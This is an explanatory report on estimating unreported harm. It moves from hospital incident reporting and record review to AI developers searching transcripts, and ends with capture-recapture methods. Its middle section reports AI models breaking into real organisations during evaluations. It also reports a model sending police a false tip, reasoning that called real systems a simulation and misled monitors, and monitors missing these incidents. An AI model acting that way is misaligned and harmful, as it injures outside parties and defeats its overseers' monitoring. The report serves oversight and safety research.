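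*More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 and found that problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82 percent of them. Bad input may be the main danger, but a blurred scan is also much easier to notice than a wrong conclusion from a clear one, so most reports would probably involve input problems even if wrong conclusions were more common.

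### When a missed diagnosis looks normal

Suppose mammogram-reading software marks a scan as clear, a hurried radiologist agrees, and eighteen months later the patient's doctor finds a tumour. Radiologists missed tumours before they had AI, and some cancers grow quickly between scans, so the doctor has no particular reason to suspect the software. To attribute the delayed diagnosis to the device, someone would have to retrieve the old scan, see that the tumour was already visible, and find out what the software had reported. Even then, the manufacturer may consider the miss part of the device's known error rate, not a malfunction.

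Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how many misses can build up in this way. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from a widely used product with the records of a large Michigan hospital system. At the alert threshold tested, the software failed to flag 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent.

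Not all 1,709 misses caused injuries, since doctors recognised and treated many of the patients without the software's help. A missing alert looks the same whether a patient is healthy or has sepsis, so staff had little reason to report any single miss as a device failure. The researchers could count the misses because the hospital's records showed who had developed sepsis, whether or not the software had raised an alert.

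## How did hospitals discover how much harm went unreported?

Other researchers have long searched patients' records, as the sepsis researchers did, to measure how often medical care injures people. They keep finding far more injuries than hospital staff report.

A hospital has two main ways to learn that medical care has injured a patient. Staff can file an incident report, much as pilots report close calls. In record review, reviewers read a random sample of patient records and look for signs of adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care and not by the patient's illness. An adverse event doesn't have to involve a mistake. An allergic reaction to penicillin counts even if nobody could have known about the allergy.

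Reviewers can estimate total harm from patient records because they choose the records at random and know how many patients the sample represents. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients in a year, and reviewers find 40 adverse events in 200 randomly chosen records. The hospital probably had about 2,000 adverse events that year. The reviewers can then check whether staff reported each of the 40. If staff reported 4, the reporting system's sensitivity is about 10 percent, although with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3 to 24 percent.

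### One patient's record

Reading every page of a record can take a long time, so in 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US organisation that works on patient safety, developed a shortcut called the Global Trigger Tool. It lists 54 triggers, which are clues that harm may have occurred, such as a fall, a return to surgery or the use of an antidote. Two trained reviewers, usually nurses, each look through the record for triggers and closely read only the parts related to the ones they find. They spend at most 20 minutes on each record.

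A hypothetical 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, enters hospital with pneumonia. A reviewer sees in her medication record that she received vitamin K, which reverses warfarin, on the fourth day. This is a trigger, but it doesn't prove harm, because doctors may also give vitamin K to prepare a patient for an operation.

The reviewer therefore checks the laboratory results and finds that her blood was clotting much too slowly. The doctors' notes show that she had started an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin, and nobody had reduced her warfarin dose. According to the nursing notes, she bled from the bowel and needed a transfusion. She went home three days later than planned.

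The two reviewers compare their findings and pass them to a physician, who makes the final decision. They have to judge whether the patient's care contributed to the bleeding, which is the attribution stage of the reporting chain. The record makes that fairly easy here, but it would be harder if she had come in with a bleeding ulcer.

The last step is to grade the harm. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) uses an adapted version of the tool, and its *Adverse Events Toolkit* (2023) sets out five levels of harm.

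| Level | Harm | What it could mean for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| E | Temporary, but needed treatment | The bleeding stops quickly and she goes home on time |
| F | Longer stay or a higher level of care | She stays three extra days |
| G | Permanent | Bleeding in the brain damages her speech |
| H | Needed life-saving treatment | Her heart stops and staff revive her |
| I | May have contributed to death | She dies after the bleeding |

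Her case is level F. The levels come from an index of medication errors, in which levels A to D cover errors that harmed nobody. HHS OIG leaves those levels out and usually doesn't count an abnormal test result without symptoms. If the woman's blood had been just as thin but she had not bled, the reviewers would have recorded no harm, even though the doctors had made the same mistake.

### The Harvard method

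The trigger tool is a simplified descendant of the method used in the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined about 30,000 records of patients treated in New York in 1984. The study began as research into negligence and malpractice. Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013) compare the two methods in *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*. In the Harvard method, a nurse reads the whole record with no time limit and checks it against 18 broad criteria, such as an unexpected death or an unplanned return to the operating room. Then physicians, usually two for each record, independently judge whether medical care caused an injury.

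The original Harvard study counted an injury only if it prolonged the hospital stay, left the patient disabled at discharge or led to death. If the woman with the bleeding had gone home on time and in good health, the trigger tool would have counted her at level E, but the Harvard study would have left her out. Studies like Harvard's also usually count only the worst event per patient.

This is one reason the published rates differ so much. The Harvard study found adverse events in about 4 percent of patients, while later studies with the trigger tool have often found them in 20 to 30 percent. Much of that gap comes from the definition, so it doesn't show that hospitals became several times more dangerous.

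### How much staff had reported

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) used three methods to look for harm to the same 795 patients, who had stayed in three large US hospitals in October 2004. The methods were the trigger tool, staff reports and the Patient Safety Indicators, software that looks for harm in the diagnosis codes a hospital assigns at discharge. Together they found 393 adverse events.

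| Method | Adverse events found | Share of the 393 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 90% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 9% |
| Staff reports | 4 | 1% |

Staff reports included none of the 22 events that threatened a patient's life or contributed to a death. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the trigger tool missed events too, 39 in all, including four of the eight that contributed to a death. Those 39 are the events counted under the other two methods, since the three counts add up to exactly 393 and so list no event twice.

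The researchers had chosen these hospitals for their strong safety programmes, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the lack of reports. One of the three hospitals had 174 of the 393 events, and its staff had reported none of them. It would have looked like the safest of the three in a comparison based on staff reports.

At the same hospital, a separate team led by physicians read everything available about each patient, including records from before and after the stay. The trigger tool found 94.9 percent of the patients this review identified as having had an adverse event, the Patient Safety Indicators found 5.8 percent, and staff reports found none. The trigger tool did best, and all the researchers had ties to the institute that developed it and partly funded the study. The review also relied on written records, so the 94.9 percent is a share of only those patients whose harm was documented.

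The 1 percent figure is also too uncertain for estimating the total number of adverse events from staff reports, because it is based on only four reports. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.6 percent, so each report could represent anywhere from about 40 to 360 adverse events.

Staff at a Swedish university hospital reported a larger share of adverse events, but still only 6.3 percent. For *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014), one team reviewed 20 random records a month for four years. It found 271 adverse events in 960 records, of which staff had reported 17.

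Hospital staff can file thousands of reports a year without reporting most of the harm to patients. Staff at this hospital readily filed reports, submitting 24,834 over the four years, while the hospital admitted 128,100 patients of the kind the team sampled. If the sample was typical, those patients had about 36,000 adverse events, of which staff reported about 2,300. Most of the 24,834 reports must therefore have been about something else, such as near misses, hazards or patients outside the sampled departments.

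### Why staff did not report

HHS OIG had reviewers look for harm in the records of Medicare patients, mostly people over 65, who left hospital in October 2008. It then asked the hospitals for any incident reports on the harm the reviewers found. All 189 hospitals it surveyed had a reporting system, but HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimates that these systems captured only 14 percent of the harm.

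Hospital administrators thought that 62 percent of all the events went unreported because staff had not seen them as something to report, and that another 25 percent were of a kind staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Only the smaller group looks like strict underreporting. In the larger group, a nurse may have treated the bleeding and written it down without seeing it as an injury from care. Staff also tended to assume that incident reports were for mistakes, according to *The OIG on incident reporting beyond the headlines*.

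HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reports that hospitals had failed to capture 49 percent of those 266 events and had captured 94, or 35 percent. It was unclear whether they had captured the remaining 16 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The share that hospitals missed could be as high as 65 percent.

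The hospitals' reasons for the missed events appear in TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*:

| Reason | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event harm | 46% |
| Staff could not tell it apart from the patient's illness | 20% |
| Recording such events was not standard practice | 16% |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it | 8% |
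| The problem arose after discharge | 4% |

These explanations date from 2023, about five years after the patients went home, so some are probably reconstructions. But they match the earlier survey's finding that the main obstacle was recognising harm.

Some harm goes unreported because HHS OIG and hospital staff define harm differently. HHS OIG counts a known side effect as harm if it needs treatment, even when the patient accepted the risk in advance. Many hospital staff see the same side effect as a normal part of care. HHS OIG also judged that better care could have prevented only 43 percent of the harm, so a hospital that mainly wants to prevent mistakes has some reason to ignore part of the rest. That doesn't explain everything, though, since the hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm.

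The two studies measured different things, so the fall from 86 percent missed to 49 percent is not a direct measure of progress. The 2012 figure covers only incident reports, while the 2025 figure covers any system a hospital used to track harm. In the later study, record review had flagged 54 percent of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring 40 percent. Hospitals may have become better at searching for harm while their staff reported no more of it than before.

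Federal programmes or state laws also required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but hospitals reported only 5 of those 15, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Two of the unreported events contributed to deaths. In one, a patient with dying intestinal tissue had waited five days for surgery. Some hospitals wrongly believed that their cases did not meet the reporting criteria, and others could not tell whether they had filed a report.

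Hospitals also reported 7 events voluntarily, so outsiders are known to have learned of 12 of the 266, or 4.5 percent. The true number may be somewhat higher, because HHS OIG did not count reports to patient safety organisations, which federal law keeps confidential.

### When two teams read the same records

Record reviewers miss some harm too. Unbeck and colleagues gave 350 records from a Swedish orthopaedic department to two teams, each with a nurse and two physicians. One team used the Harvard method and the other used the trigger tool, but both used the same broad definition of harm. The teams eventually identified 160 adverse events between them. Before they saw each other's findings, the Harvard team had found 151 and the trigger-tool team had found 99.

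Each team then looked at the events that only the other had found, and the Harvard team's total rose to 155 and the trigger-tool team's to 137. Most of the events the trigger-tool team had missed were minor, such as pressure ulcers or trouble urinating after surgery, but it had also missed a blood clot in the lung and a case in which surgeons first performed the wrong operation.

This doesn't prove that the Harvard method is better, because each method had only one team and the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people. The Harvard team included an orthopaedic surgeon and a nurse who knew the department's computer system, and the other team had neither. The trigger-tool reviewers also started out thinking that a drip leaking into the surrounding tissue was too trivial to count. The nurse who read whole records was also faster, taking a median of three minutes per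 record compared with eight for the nurse who searched for triggers.

Most triggers are false alarms. In the same study, the trigger-tool team found 737 triggers, of which 30 percent were related to an adverse event. Among the common triggers, a complication after surgery was the most informative, indicating harm 49 times out of 64. Anti-nausea drugs indicated harm 1 time out of 74, and vitamin K, the clue in the invented case, 0 times out of 9.

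*Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies from 37 countries, but only 34 of them gave any predictive value. The Global Trigger Tool had an average positive predictive value of 54.5 percent and an average sensitivity of 86.6 percent, compared with 43.9 and 84.5 percent for the Harvard method. These averages come from a handful of studies with different patients and definitions, so they are a weak basis for ranking the two methods, although the reviewers recommend the trigger tool.

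The review's specificity figure for the Harvard method, 11.5 percent, is hard to believe. It means the method correctly cleared only about one in nine unharmed patients. The figure comes from a single Spanish study, in which the method flagged 74 percent of harmed patients. If both numbers described the same group of patients, the method would have flagged a larger share of unharmed patients (88.5 percent) than of harmed ones, and choosing records at random would have worked better.

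Reviewers who use the same tool also disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. In studies of the trigger tool, kappa has ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, according to *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022). The average across the paper's 54 studies was 30 adverse events per 100 admissions, but the studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anywhere from 5 to 165. The rate can exceed 100 because one patient can suffer several events.

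A hospital with a high rate may therefore just have stricter reviewers than other hospitals. Comparisons over time are more reliable if the same people do all the reviewing, as in Rutberg and colleagues' study. It found no significant change in the rate over four years, despite several safety campaigns at the hospital.

### Harm that nobody wrote down

Reviewers who rely on medical records miss harms that were never recorded, such as a fall at night that the patient tells no one about. Classen and colleagues note that researchers who watch care as it happens find more adverse events than those who only read records, so they expect the true rates to be higher than their own. An AI developer that searches conversation transcripts likewise misses harms that don't appear in them.

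Reviewers can also miss harm if the records they read cover too short a period. For 40 of the 197 patients with an adverse event at the Swedish hospital, the event happened during their stay but was detected only in the month after they went home.

Even when an injury is well documented, the records may omit some of what contributed to it. For example, the notes could show that a patient received sepsis treatment too late, but not that the software used to predict sepsis had raised no alert.

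### Software that searches records

Software can look for triggers in every patient's record instead of a small sample. Classen and colleagues tested one early program at a single hospital. It used many more diagnosis codes than the Patient Safety Indicators and found 46.6 percent of harmed patients, far more than the indicators' 5.8 percent but still less than half. It correctly cleared 90.1 percent of the unharmed patients. At those rates, if a third of patients suffer harm, about 70 percent of the patients it flags will have been harmed.

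Newer programs use machine learning or language processing to search the text of the notes. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues found only limited evidence of how accurate these programs are, and concluded that clinicians still need to confirm what the software finds. Their search ended in October 2024, so their findings offer little evidence about the language models hospitals could use now.

### What staff reports do better

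Staff reports remain the better source for near misses. Suppose a pharmacist had noticed the interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic in time to prevent the woman's bleeding. Reviewers would find no harm in her record, but a report from the pharmacist could lead the hospital to add a warning to its prescribing software.

Incident reports can also explain why something happened. A medical record might show that a nurse gave the wrong drug, but not that the two drugs came in nearly identical boxes. The administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed for its 2012 report knew that incident reports gave an incomplete picture of how often harm occurred, but still relied on them, mainly because they valued the first-hand accounts.

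Reports can also be much faster than record reviews. A nurse can file a report on the day of an injury, but HHS OIG did not publish its review of the records of patients discharged in October 2018 until May 2022.

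## Can AI developers find unreported harm by searching their logs?

Developers can find unreported harm by searching their logs, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it found break-ins that the victims had not noticed. AI companies hold transcripts of what a model wrote and, when it works as an agent, of the commands it ran. These transcripts are similar to the patient records that hospital reviewers read, and a search can find harm that nobody complained about. But the company must have kept the right transcripts, searched all of them and understood what they showed, and Anthropic had trouble with the last two.

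### How Anthropic found three break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026, Anthropic, which ran similar tests, checked whether its own models had done anything like it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. By July 24, staff had found three intrusions into real organisations, the earliest from April.

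All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a closed network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag at a fictional company, came across a real company with almost the same name, and attacked that one. It did this in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data.
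- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of them, at a security company, leaked credentials that the model used to get into the company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

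Anthropic contacted the organisations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Without the search, these intrusions would probably have gone undetected. The transcripts also made them easy to attribute. A company that finds an intruder in its database may be unable to tell whether it was a person or an AI model, let alone whose model it was.

### Transcripts that nobody searched

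The July search was incomplete. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs instead of scanning everything. In August, staff found a set of transcripts that the agent had missed while they were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. These runs also had internet access, and one contained a fourth intrusion, from January.

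SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the target a network address that another machine was using. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test setup prevented it. It then reached a real organisation's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

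After this discovery, Anthropic searched far more widely.

| Search | Transcripts covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | Three intrusions |
| August | The set missed in July | A fourth intrusion |
| Wider scan, first stage | About 481 million | 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access |
| Wider scan, second stage | 9.2 million | The same four intrusions, and no others as severe |

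In the first stage, software looked for clues such as public web addresses, much as hospital reviewers look for triggers. Claude then reviewed only the 1.9 percent of transcripts that contained such clues.

The scan found all four known intrusions again, but four cases are a small test. A method that catches only half of such intrusions would still catch all four 1 time in 16. The four were also much alike, since they all came from exercises built by the same partner, and a different kind of intrusion might be harder to spot. The scan is good evidence that break-ins like these were very rare in the transcripts it covered, but weaker evidence that there were only four.

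Before July, Anthropic had searched much less. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

Sampling works well for common harms, as the hospital studies showed, but badly for rare ones. The four intrusions happened across seven runs. If a company reviewed a random 1 percent of its runs (a hypothetical figure), it would have about a 7 percent chance of picking at least one of those seven.

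### When a transcript misleads its reader

A search can also find the right transcript and still miss the harm. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. If that had been true, publishing a malicious package would have harmed nobody, so a reviewer who believed it would have had no reason to raise an alarm.

Anthropic tested how one of its automated monitors would have handled this run. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, and the company concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

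Anthropic's staff had also trusted the model's reasoning too much. In July, the company wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

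In one of the experiments behind this change, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of it likely to have come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system when it saw the evidence without the preceding context. But the researchers did not conclude that it was lying, because they found no evidence that it knew its reasoning was misleading.

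This misreading changed how serious the incident seemed, but not the number of incidents counted. If a monitor had made the same mistake, it could have changed the count as well.

Hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem in general. The same monitor flagged the research model's intrusion, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. This may have been luck. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of the replays. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without it, and investigate whatever either flags, though people would have more false alarms to check.

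People make mistakes with those checks too. Anthropic uses software to find faulty training tasks, such as ones a model can pass by cheating. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### A false tip among ordinary web tasks

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more incidents, including the 20 incomplete visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), a model filed one of the applications in May and the other 19 in August, after the search for break-ins had begun. Stan (2026) adds in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that officials processed none of the applications.

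The tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description.

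The model sent the tip on July 18, but the police system flagged it as spam and no investigator received it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says that neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip for 72 days, until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28.

Anthropic had announced the result of its scan of 481 million transcripts on September 9, less than three weeks before it found the tip. The announcement was still consistent with the facts, because it ruled out only other incidents of similar severity, and Anthropic considers the forms much less serious than the break-ins. But a reader who took it to mean the models had done no other harm would have been wrong.

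The tip would also have been easy to overlook. A break-in leaves distinctive traces in a transcript, such as stolen passwords and attempts to get past a login page. Filling in a website form is ordinary work for an agent, and this case was harmful only because the agent gave real police a false statement. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which harms to look for, and will probably miss any it didn't think of. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

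### Estimating harm in customers' conversations

Customers tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, whereas test transcripts contain little private information. To find out how often its product harms customers, a developer has to analyze millions of private conversations while letting its staff read as few as possible.

Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in a 2024 paper. It works in four steps:

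1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out details that could identify anyone.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A language model writes a title and a description for each group.
4. The system discards groups that come from too few people, and a model checks the rest for private information.

Analysts then see, for example, what share of conversations were about debt, without seeing what any one person wrote. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. That is accurate enough to show what people mainly use a chatbot for. The test doesn't show that Clio can measure a harm that occurs in one conversation in 1,000, because Clio's errors could be many times larger than that.

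Clio also revealed mistakes in the classifiers that Anthropic already used to find misuse. The classifiers had wrongly flagged some harmless conversations, such as those about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons, and had missed some harmful content when users asked for translations. But Clio hides small groups of conversations to protect privacy, so if a chatbot gave the same dangerous advice to three people, an analyst might never see it.

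In a study published in 2026, Anthropic used a privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment". The term covers conversations that could lead people to believe false things about the world, adopt judgements that are not really their own or act against their own values. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* gives the rate for distorted beliefs as about 1 in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, the sample contained roughly 1,150 such conversations.

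That figure is for severe cases, where "severe" refers to the potential for harm. For example, the classifier could detect a chatbot agreeing that a user's family was plotting against them, but usually not whether the user believed it or acted on it. The 1 in 1,300 is therefore a rate of risky conversations. The rate of actual harm could be much lower, or it could be higher if conversations that looked harmless misled people.

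Users rated conversations with more potential for disempowerment higher than other conversations. A company that relied on complaints would miss most of these conversations and might conclude that they were among its best. The study also found that such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend is based on conversations that users had sent feedback on, so it may partly reflect a change in who sends feedback or what they choose to rate.

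OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, which came to 1.2 million people out of about 800 million weekly users at the time. It warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the estimate considerably.

The reason is that even a very low rate of false alarms adds up when nearly everyone is unaffected. If an analyst knows how often the classifier is wrong, there is a simple correction:

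true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate in this table is the share of unaffected users whom the classifier flags. OpenAI did not publish that rate or the classifier's sensitivity with its estimate, so the error rates here are invented. In every row, the classifier flags 0.15 percent of users.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True share of users | People per week |
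|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 500,000 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.30% | 2.4 million |

In the second row, two-thirds of the people the classifier flags are unaffected, even though it correctly clears 999 of every 1,000 unaffected users. The true number could be less than half of OpenAI's estimate or twice as large. These examples also don't cover people who plan suicide without giving a chatbot any sign of it.

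The estimate also counts people at risk, regardless of how ChatGPT replied to them. To estimate harm, OpenAI would need to know how often the replies made things worse. It has had experts grade its models' replies in test conversations, but the experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

### Harm that happens outside the chat

A transcript usually ends before the harm begins, so it rarely shows whether a user followed bad advice. Even Anthropic's very detailed transcripts had this gap. The log could show that the model had submitted the false tip, but only the police could know that the tip had gone no further. After the PyPI incident, Anthropic could say only that it believed all 15 affected systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

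To learn what happened to users after their conversations, a developer could ask them to answer follow-up surveys or, with their consent, let researchers link the conversations to medical records. The people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and surveys would miss users who have died.

### Missing transcripts

Developers also can't search logs that were deleted or never kept. Users delete conversations, developers delete old ones to protect privacy, and some business contracts provide for the developer to keep nothing. Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days and the January intrusion after about seven months. Both came from its own tests, and it had kept the transcripts. A service that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the records of both by then.

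Other transcripts never reach the developer, such as those from open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Outside organisations may also keep the records of tests they run. On August 4, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. A search limited to Anthropic's tests could not have found that incident.

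Keeping all conversations for longer would make searches more complete, but it would create a store of intimate conversations that hackers could steal and courts could demand. A reasonable compromise might be to keep a small random sample under strict controls, along with any conversation that a classifier flags. Developers could use the sample to estimate how often the classifier misses a fairly common harm, but it would probably contain no cases of harms as rare as the break-ins.

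### Developers judging themselves

In all these searches, the developer chose which transcripts to search, defined the harm and decided what to publish. In Anthropic's wider scan, the reviewer was also one of its own models. Outsiders can't tell from a developer's report what the developer didn't look for. There is no sign that Anthropic set out to hide the incidents, since it published findings that embarrassed it, including its mistakes in the July search.

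Outsiders have already helped expose some of the gaps. Anthropic found the fourth intrusion while preparing material for METR. In April 2026, an outside tip led it to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the unauthorised access within 90 minutes of finding out.

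An outside investigator needs enough access to look beyond the cases the company has selected. Anthropic's agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the known intrusions and lets employees share confidential information. That should allow METR to find any further incidents as well as check Anthropic's account of the four known ones.

In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unusual network traffic before July 23, whether anyone collected network logs of the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. They wrote that Anthropic had not answered these questions when lawmakers first asked them on August 10. Network logs would be a valuable check on the transcripts because they would record connections to outside systems even if the model had written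 that the whole internet was a simulation.

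## How can events that nobody recorded be estimated?

Network logs and transcripts are two incomplete records of the same events. Comparing them can reveal mistakes in either one, and if the two searches work independently, the overlap between their results also shows roughly how many events both missed. Researchers can also estimate unrecorded events by checking a random sample, planting test cases, surveying the people at risk or studying how the count changes when scrutiny suddenly increases.

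All these methods need something besides the recorded count. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain why in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, using the case of an inspector who misses some defects. Suppose the inspector finds an average of four defects per item (an invented figure). The true average may be four, if the inspector finds every defect, or 40, if the inspector finds one in ten. Further counting by the same inspector can't show which is true.

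### Two overlapping lists

Capture-recapture comes from biology. A biologist catches n1 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. Later the biologist catches n2 fish and finds that m of them have tags. If tagged fish are as easy to catch as the others, the tagged share of the second catch should be about the same as the tagged share of the whole lake, which holds N fish:

m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

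The same formula works for lists of events. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one list has 400 AI incidents, another has 300, and 120 incidents are on both. The first list contains 120 of the second list's 300 incidents, or 40 percent. If it also contains 40 percent of all incidents, there are 400 / 0.4 = 1,000 in total. Together, the two lists contain 580 different incidents, so about 420 are on neither.

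The estimate is unstable when the two lists share few incidents. For hypothetical lists of 40 and 30 incidents, the estimated total is 1,200 if they share one incident and 600 if they share two. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, used a refined version of the formula to estimate how many cause-and-effect relationships people believe in. They concluded that existing surveys had captured 0.198 percent of them, with an uncertainty of 0.174 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate.

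Their entries were short phrases, and different phrases could describe the same thing, so they had to use software to decide which ones matched. AI incidents are also hard to match, because one list may include a lawsuit and another the death that led to it. If an analyst failed to recognise 30 of the 120 shared incidents in the example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,333. False entries also inflate the estimate. If 40 of the first list's 400 incidents never happened and appear on no other list, the correct estimate is 360 × 300 / 120 = 900.

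Sometimes nobody can match the entries at all, for instance because privacy rules prevent two organisations from comparing names. Gadrich and Katriel show that the counts alone can be enough if two inspectors have checked many items. An item with unusually many defects tends to give both inspectors a high count, so the covariance, which measures how far their counts rise and fall together, contains information about how much they detect:

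defects per item = (average count 1 × average count 2) / covariance

In one simulation, each item had ten defects on average, and one inspector found 40 percent of them while the other found 70 percent. Their average counts are then 4 and 7, and the covariance between their counts is 2.8. Dividing the product of the averages by the covariance gives 28 / 2.8 = 10, the true average. The method is less precise than one that matches the defects found by both inspectors. With 100 items, its estimates typically missed the true value by about a quarter.

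A chatbot company and a crisis line could try this with weekly counts, but only if use of the chatbot stayed level. If use grew, both counts would rise with it, which would make the covariance too large and the estimate too low.

### Lists that share their sources

Capture-recapture with two lists depends on the lists being independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, but the editors of the second list read the first one and copy from it. The lists still have 400 and 300 entries, but they share 200 instead of 120. The formula gives 600, only 100 more than the 500 incidents already recorded. In general, if the overlap is k times as large as it would be by chance, the estimate is the true total divided by k.

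The estimated total can also be too low if the people compiling the lists don't copy each other but all use the same newspapers. In another invented example, newspapers report 500 of 1,000 harms. One list includes 300 of those 500, another independently includes 250, and 150 are on both. The formula gives 300 × 250 / 150 = 500, which is the number of harms in the newspapers and leaves out the other 500. A third list based on newspapers would not help, because harms that no list could include don't affect how much the lists overlap.

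No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to AI incident databases. Since the main databases draw mostly on news stories, the method would at best estimate how many AI incidents had reached the press. That number would be useful to an editor looking for missed stories, but it would not measure AI harm.

The overlap may be easy to obtain. Jiao and colleagues combined 1,143 incidents involving children from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed the duplicates but did not report their number, which is m in the formula.

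Deciding what counts as one event would be harder. The AI Incident Database and the OECD define incidents differently, and Mengesha and colleagues note that both include stories that combine several events. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. An article about a wave of deepfake scams might match 20 entries on another list, or none.

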